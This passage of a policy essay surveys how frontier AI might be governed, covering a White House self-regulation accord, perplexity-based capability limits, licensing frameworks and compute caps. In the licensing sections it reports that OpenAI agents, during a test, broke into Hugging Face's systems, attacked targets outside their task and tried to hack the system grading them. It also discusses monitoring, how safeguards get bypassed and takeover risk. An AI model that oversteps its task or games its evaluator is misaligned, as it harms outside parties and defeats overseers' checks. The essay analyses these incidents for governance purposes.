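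The companies answer by pointing to the sacrifices they have made for safety. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On September 28, OpenAI also withheld the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it had failed to meet internal safety standards. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, told Axios that he would prefer a formal policy for reporting serious incidents and that the lack of one was an industry-wide problem. The paused projects and the withheld release count against the idea that safety rules are only marketing, but they don't show what a company would do if a pause had to last a year.

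Customers also have little recourse when a company turns them away. When the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5, Legion LegalTech could sue and ask a judge to strike down the order. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model on its own, Legion would mostly have had to rely on its contract, because private companies are generally free to choose their customers. A security firm that Anthropic leaves out of Glasswing has no general right to be told why.

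The companies reply in part that they are widening access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and that it would expand its verification programme. Customers can also go to a competitor. OpenAI was offering defenders an alternative within about five weeks of Glasswing's launch. Having an alternative helps when two companies sell something similar, but much less when one is months ahead, which is also when the decision about whom to admit matters most.

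### The White House accord

Brockman was at the White House on September 29, while OpenAI's training was still paused. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord there with President Trump on the safety of "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The accord begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

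Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. The company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

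The companies promised to have controls and to have them inspected, but each still decides what its controls should allow. None of the four layers limits what a model may be able to do or who may use it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and said, "They're going to police themselves." The accord is not legally enforceable, though the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law later. Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he meant as an improvement on companies grading only their own.

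### A common ceiling on capability

The signatories also agreed to meet and set standards, and in November OpenAI proposed one. The company had already raised the idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among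 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.1.

Pachocki expects models to gain further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he cannot predict which ones. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure for this purpose.

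Eight days later Brockman and Sam Altman put the same idea more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what people intend, if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

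Neither text gives a figure or a date for the first limit. Reuters noted that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called his own version "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Microsoft responded by running one of its models on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819. The two companies' scores can now be compared, although each company still reports its own.

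The largest gap is enforcement. The November proposals name no enforcer, whereas OpenAI's 2023 text included an international authority with powers of inspection. In September, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce mandatory safety standards, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until such standards existed. Altman and Brockman also wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. So even the people making the industry's offer do not claim that companies should settle the question alone, and are closer to saying that companies should start because nobody else is ready.

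### Rivals and competition law

OpenAI's leaders acknowledge the main difficulty with voluntary restraint. They paused in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and staff, and the most capable models may end up with whoever was least careful. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks, but each company chose when to slow down, without an agreement between them. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing advanced models while their leaders called for a slower pace.

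The companies answer with shared standards, since none of them falls behind if they all stop at the same line. But all six signatories of the accord are American. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and a promise among American companies does not address that objection.

An agreement between AI companies to limit use could also be illegal. American courts treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as one of the plainest violations of section 1 of the Sherman Act. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering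 would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Neither of OpenAI's November texts discusses competition law, though Altman and Brockman insist that developers must keep competing and that standards should allow for different technical approaches. That may help, because courts are more tolerant of genuine safety standards than of agreements to produce less. Publishing test scores probably carries less legal risk. A joint promise not to train any model past a certain score looks much more like a limit on output, and courts have not yet ruled on such a promise. According to Mint, Altman has presented the discussion of perplexity as a way to carry out the White House accord, but a president's signature would not protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from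 officials does not give immunity, which must come from Congress.

Each company could avoid the legal problem by adopting the same limit without an agreement, but it would then have no assurance that the others would keep to it.

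## The view that a public authority should license the strongest models

A law would give every company that assurance, because it would bind careless developers as well as careful ones. But the main argument for licensing would hold even if there were only one AI company. If a model helps someone spread a disease or shut down a power grid, most of the victims will be people who never bought it or agreed to the risk. The seller keeps the revenue but bears only a small part of the harm, so it has reason to accept risks that those people would refuse. Hugging Face was in the same position as those people in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test that Hugging Face had no part in.

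Lawsuits correct some of this. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains that the threat of being sued works badly if a company could never pay for all the harm or if victims are unlikely to bring a successful case, but works better than regulation if the company understands the danger much better than officials do. AI developers know their models best, which counts in favour of liability. But a pandemic could cost more than any of them is worth, and victims might never learn that a model had helped the attacker. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that companies should stay liable for harm they carelessly cause but that liability alone will not keep people safe.

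AI companies have asked for a public authority before. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capability. In the same month OpenAI proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Neither proposal became law, and the detailed designs for such an authority date from 2026.

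### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic used to mainly support transparency laws such as SB 53, which make developers publish information about their models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei went further in June, citing Mythos Preview as evidence that frontier models now endanger banks, infrastructure and national security. He wanted AI models to pass technical inspections before launch, as aircraft do. Alongside his essay, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government.

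The framework covers only developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FLOP threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, puts the training of today's leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. Coverage therefore depends mostly on the financial condition. That condition exempts start-ups, which partly answers the charge that licensing protects incumbents, but it would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually have to replace the FLOP threshold.

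Covered developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Starting within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk.

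Anthropic offers several options for what the government could do next. In one, an agency could act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards running.

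The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict access to a model already in use. These powers are closer to recalling a product and suspending its maker. They are not strictly licensing, because a developer can launch a model without prior approval.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders for imminent dangers, or require it to hold all models of equal capability to the same standard. Another option would stop officials from acting on their own assessment of risk, so an official who thought a model dangerous could not intervene if the paperwork was in order and both the company and its evaluator disagreed. The evaluator's judgement would then be decisive, so it matters a great deal who picks the evaluator.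 Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* dates Amodei's essay to June 10, two days before the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts, according to WDIV's *Anthropic says has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

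### Slowing training as well as release

The June framework dealt mostly with deployed models, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had used the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave that incident as one of two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thought it had sped up progress drastically since about the summer.

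The September essay proposed three steps. Companies would bring in outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees, as some banks already have supervisors working alongside their staff. Democratic countries and their AI companies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, they would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he expected an extra year or two of safety research to greatly reduce the danger.

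On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, set out its five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks before they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
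2. Government agencies, or private testers with a government licence, test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A much more capable new model may not help to develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety and security work. An agency could extend the wait.
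5. An agency sets thresholds of capability and blocks models that cross one without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle comes closest to true licensing because a model above the threshold stays blocked until its developer has met the safety requirements, whether or not anyone expects it to cause harm soon. The second principle requires a regulator to find that a particular model is too risky. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei suggested the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when to block a model. He was also open to limits on computing power, but preferred blocking because it rewards developers for making their models safer.

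The waiting period is simpler to apply, since officials would mostly just have to count days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

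Even the longer wait would delay progress by less than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. In 60 days with the old model, researchers get through what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. Six such waits would delay progress by four months. The doubling is realistic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The tripling is an assumption, and a bigger jump between models would make each wait delay progress more. A developer might also avoid the rule by training a series of slightly better models, none of which counts as "much more capable" than the last.

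Anthropic has taken other steps without a law. It put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, on top of dozens already moved, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also paused the general release of some new models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could drop any of them next year, which is a good argument for the legislation he wants.

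Some critics think the legislation would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. Zvi objects that the leading companies already test their models and write risk reports, and that a company could technically meet a legal duty to do so without learning or revealing much. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own decisions.

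### What legislators and regulators have proposed

Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July that would make early government access to models compulsory but leave the decision to release them with the developer. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would test the model and share guidance, which the developer could ignore. The bill does not require the tests to be finished before release or explain what happens if the NSA needs longer than 21 days.

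Warner's bill would define a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, and leave the tests to a new board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. A developer that refused access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on sale, a minimum of $36.5 million over a year. That minimum is about 7% of revenue for a company just meeting Anthropic's $500 million threshold, but it would be trivial for the largest companies unless the government sought more. King & Spalding did not expect the bill to pass in its current form before the end of this Congress.

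In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte have put forward bipartisan proposals that, according to King & Spalding, focus on transparency and safety standards. By that description, the proposals are closer to SB 53 than to licensing.

The European Commission already has a stronger power than Warner would give the NSA. The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is also not licensing, because nobody needs the Commission's approval before selling a model in Europe. The Act mostly excludes research and testing before a model reaches the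 market, so it may not apply to an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Amodei's first two principles would cover that earlier stage.

China's commerce ministry proposed licences for a different purpose, to control AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft, which was published on October 16 and covers 23 AI technologies. A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department treated use of a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export. The Chinese draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, but the draft would not stop a company from selling a dangerous model in China.

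### Licensing the users

All these designs regulate the developer or the model. A public authority could also decide who may use each model, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for their strongest hacking tools. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access for regulators to administer.

Tier 1 is for learning. Its models are deliberately limited, and anyone can use them anonymously or download their weights. Tier 2 is for research, development and business. As models in this tier become more capable, users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring. Tier 3 contains the most capable models, which only vetted organisations can use, and only for approved purposes. The provider records every use, can cut a user off, and does not publish the weights.

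Toh and Jain assign a model to a tier by looking at four things:

- its general ability, including its results on tests for dangerous skills;
- how independently it acts, on a scale from 0 (it only answers prompts) to 4 (it can acquire resources or create further agents);
- how much harm it could do in the field where people use it;
- its declared purpose and its safety record.

The highest tier on any of the four applies. A tutoring program's educational purpose would not keep it in Tier 1 if it could also plan cyberattacks.

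That rule prevents an obvious evasion, but it could also put many ordinary products in Tier 3. An agent that works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation scores 3 for independence, which pushes it towards the top tier whatever its other abilities. Many programmers now use such agents every day. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5.2 are much narrower, because they divert only particular requests.

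Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign the tiers. Developers could do it quickly, but nobody would check their work. Legislators would have more authority, but their thresholds would be crude and slow to change. They prefer a third option, independent evaluation bodies such as national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body to publish common criteria. They compare the standards body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards but cannot enforce them. Companies adopt those standards because their equipment would otherwise not work with everyone else's. AI companies would gain no such benefit from turning customers away, so national governments would have to penalize those that don't comply.

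### What aircraft and medicine regulators measure

Amodei has compared AI regulation to the rules for aircraft and medicines. Regulators in those fields can refuse approval because they have something definite to measure.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any failure that would cause a large passenger aircraft to crash be "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers estimate this rate by measuring how often parts fail and combining the figures, rather than by flying a billion hours. If each of two independent systems fails about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

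The same calculation does not work for an AI model's safeguards, partly because their failures are not independent. A trick that gets past the model may also get past the classifier that screens its answers. Safeguards also face attackers who keep trying, whereas an aircraft part does not fail more often because someone is looking for its weaknesses. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and someone makes 300 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

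Medicine regulators judge drugs by their outcomes in people. In a typical late trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new drug or a comparison treatment and count how many in each group recover or suffer harm. The regulator then weighs benefit against harm for a particular use, so it may approve a toxic drug for cancer that it would never allow for headaches. AI licensing proposals mostly leave out the benefits. A capability threshold, for example, would count Mythos Preview's skill at finding serious flaws only as a danger, even though that skill helped defenders find thousands of them.

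AI evaluators can measure some things well, such as whether a model breaks into a simulated company network. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure proves much less, because another team might get the model to succeed with better tools or instructions. Evaluators don't yet have a good way to estimate from such a result how likely the model's release is to cause a disaster.

A regulator would also have to account for changes made to a model after approving it. Someone who makes a major change to a certified aircraft design needs a new certificate for the change. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. Approval of the original model would be little evidence that the altered copy was safe.

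The comparison therefore supports part of what Amodei wants. An agency can require tests, inspect a company's work and withdraw a model after finding a serious defect, much as the FAA grounds aircraft. It cannot yet certify that a frontier model is safe the way the FAA certifies an airliner.

### Slow procedures and scarce expertise

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Licensing could be slow both when legislators write the law and each time officials review a model.

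Reviews as long as those for medicines would be far too slow. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in ten months, after a 60-day initial check. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading American AI companies, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A developer that had to wait a year for approval could therefore lose its whole lead.

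But nobody is proposing a year-long delay. Warner's bill allows 21 days, half the delay that Anthropic has imposed on its own next model. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and OpenAI voluntarily stopped training its best models for 11 days in September. Compared with those delays, a review of three or four weeks is tolerable. But officials can learn little in that time, which is one reason to have evaluators inside the company while it is still training the model.

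Writing the law is slower. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei admitting that legislation takes time and suggesting that companies set standards together in the meantime. Legislators can also omit figures from the statute that would soon be outdated. Warner leaves the tests to NIST's board, and Anthropic wants an agency to review its thresholds every year. An agency with emergency powers can move very fast. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, although that case also shows the risk of acting before anyone has agreed on the evidence.

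A licensing authority would find it harder to get expertise than to act quickly. Hot Air argues that hardly anyone outside the frontier companies understands their work well enough to regulate it, and that the outside auditors have close ties to Anthropic. The first claim is too strong, because Amazon's researchers found the gap in Fable 5's safeguards, and METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, METR and Redwood are small non-profits, and none of these researchers work for a government. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Its framework would require evaluators to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and would provide public or pooled money so that they need not depend on the companies they assess.

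*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a similar framework from OpenAI, argues that the framework's duties must be introduced in order and have prerequisites it doesn't state. An agency cannot compare two companies' risk reports until somebody has settled how to measure the risks, and it cannot require licensed evaluators before any exist. Even evaluators who are invited in may not see enough. Zvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

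Regulators can borrow expertise from the industry they oversee, but aviation shows the danger of doing so. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. It relied on that system for Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. According to King & Spalding, leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with them. The stockbrokers' body needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, for most rule changes. If an AI version had no such supervisor, companies would again be deciding how much risk their products should pose to the public.

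## The view that governments should cap computing power

Supporters of a compute cap want the law to limit how much computation anyone can use to train or run a model. Unlike licensing, a cap would not require an agency to judge how dangerous each model is, which evaluators cannot yet do reliably.

A cap on computing power appeals to supporters in large part because it can be applied before training begins. A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. But it learns what the model can do only once training is under way, as OpenAI did with Astra. Under a cap, OpenAI would have known beforehand whether it was allowed to start the run.

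Officials could also cap computing power without waiting for experts to agree on which abilities are dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably predict what dangers a model will pose. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

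A cap would also apply to every company alike. After the June order against Anthropic, four House members asked whether officials had held its competitors to the same standard, a question that a cap would not raise.

### Aguirre's two caps

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes one cap on the total compute behind a model and another on the speed at which it runs. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, though he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because he thinks nobody could control it.

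Aguirre would cap the total at 10^27 FLOP, counting every computation that could have affected a model's answer, including preparing the data, training the model and generating the answer. If a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, the larger model's training counts too, which stops developers from splitting one huge job into several permitted ones. Suppose the larger model took 8 × 10^26 FLOP and the smaller one 3 × 10^26. Each is below the cap, but the smaller model's total comes to 1.1 × 10^27, so nobody could lawfully run it.

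The speed cap is 10^20 FLOP per second. A chip such as the H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, so the cap corresponds to:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

Chips do not reach their peak during training. If the same 100,000 chips ran at 40% efficiency, they would perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and would reach the cap on total compute in:

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

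That is about nine and a half months. But the speed cap applies to running a model, not to training it, so a developer with a million chips could finish the same job in 29 days.

The speed cap is far above what an individual user would need. All of OpenRouter's traffic, about 2 trillion tokens a day, takes around 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, less than a twentieth of the cap. Whether a large provider would exceed the cap is less clear, because Aguirre measures speed in two ways. His formal definition counts only computation that could have changed a particular answer, so two strangers' conversations would not be added together. His rule of thumb for a model in steady use counts the whole cluster of chips that runs it, so a company could exceed the cap just by having many customers.

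When Aguirre wrote, no model had used 10^27 FLOP. Hot Air estimates that the leading models are now at about that level, so a cap set there today would keep the largest training runs at roughly their present scale. The same cap would affect companies differently, since the leading ones would have to stop scaling up while the rest caught up.

Aguirre suggests starting in the United States. The executive branch would cite national security and ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor could grant a fixed amount of time, FLOP or possibly tokens, and the model would stop when the allowance ran out. Of these plans, this one comes closest to a government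 token ration. The United States would then negotiate a treaty with China and other countries that make advanced chips, and could lift its own pause if they refused.

He accepts that compute is only a rough proxy for ability, and that better algorithms might force the authorities to keep lowering the cap. He therefore treats the cap as a backstop to other rules. Below it, he would make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous, and would require licences for the riskier models.

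Aguirre also admits that some medical advances would come later. He thinks the loss would be surprisingly small, because specialised systems need little compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. He argues that if some benefits require a more general AI, people can build it once they know how to do so safely, and that almost everyone will still enjoy them, though this argument is less reassuring for people who are already ill.

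### A treaty against larger training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a limit a thousand times lower in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit known for its pessimism about superintelligence, and published the draft treaty in November 2025. Member countries would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller runs freely.

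People could keep using the AI they already have, but they would have to do without anything much better until researchers learned to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% efficiency, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but take almost five years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could be used to evade the approval rule but would be of little use for a banned training run.

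Scher and colleagues do not think a cap on training would be enough, because researchers could keep building more capable models with the same compute. They would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to police. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

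This loses much of the simplicity that made a numerical limit attractive. An inspector can count chips, but has to use judgement to decide whether a new idea leads towards superintelligence. People would disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about which models are dangerous.

The United States and China would lead the treaty through a joint council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about anyone else, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to bind the whole world. Its members could respond to a violation with sanctions and visa bans or, if those failed, by disrupting the offending project.

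Whether such a treaty is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and believe that nobody, including regulators, knows how to keep a superintelligent system in line with human values. They add that a halt would reduce the risks of mass unemployment, war and misuse. To someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, decades without better models would be a large sacrifice for those other benefits.

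The proposal is also partly out of date, because "current AI" in November 2025 did not include Mythos Preview or its successors. A treaty that took effect now and allowed existing models would leave these in use too, so it would do little about the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict them.

### Dividing up each company's compute

Aguirre and MIRI would both limit how much compute goes into a model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, mainly concerns how each company uses the chips it has. It followed an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

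The group offers four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute for outside customers. The next would require companies to use minimum shares of their compute for customers and for safety research that they publish, for example 70% and 25%. A company with a million chips would then have at most 50,000 left for training new models and other research on making them more capable.

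The 70% rule puts the quota on the developer and guarantees the public a minimum share, whereas a token quota limits customers and leaves the developer free to run its own models as much as it likes. Customers might get more than they do now, since chips taken away from research would help relieve the shortage behind many of today's rate limits, but they would have to wait longer for better models.

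The publication rule exists because auditors would find it very hard to tell safety research from other research. A company that has to publish its code and results pays the full cost of any advance but shares the benefit with its competitors, so it has little reason to disguise ordinary research as safety work. But if everything had to be published, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on their company's best code for fear of revealing it. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow some approved exceptions, and raise the share if the research proved useful.

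Companies could also cheat with the computing power reserved for customers. A developer might sell some of it to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would put auditors inside the companies to check.

A third option is to let only older models assist AI research. The group suggests that a model should have finished training at least nine months earlier, whereas Amodei recommended a wait of two to three months in November. Customers could use a new model at once, but its developers would have to use an older one for their research. The rule would restrict developers most when progress was fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be furthest behind. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, which is harder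 than measuring shares of compute.

The last option uses no fixed numbers for compute. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months. The group acknowledges that this is enormously high by aviation standards, but in an example meant to show the method, it puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed.

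The group considers this risk limit the best of the four if a government could run it competently. A fixed share of compute slows progress most at an early stage, but the group thinks extra time will be worth more later, when AI is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. It regards shares of compute as second best, but prefers them where officials may be incompetent or malicious, because they leave less room for favouritism. Westover and Sheffield's argument against judging models one at a time, made three months later, also counts against the risk limit.

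### A quota for countries

The United States has already issued a detailed quota of computing power, although it applied to other countries. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It controlled exports of advanced chips by sorting countries into three tiers.

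The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, made up the top tier and could buy chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier consisted of about two dozen countries, including China, Russia and Iran, to which exports were effectively barred. Everyone else, from India to Switzerland, was in the middle tier, where several limits applied:

- Each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips in total from 2025 to 2027.
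- A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double that to about 100,000.
- A local company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance, which rose to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027.
- A single buyer could import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's quota.

American and allied cloud companies could get general approval to build data centres in the middle tier, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

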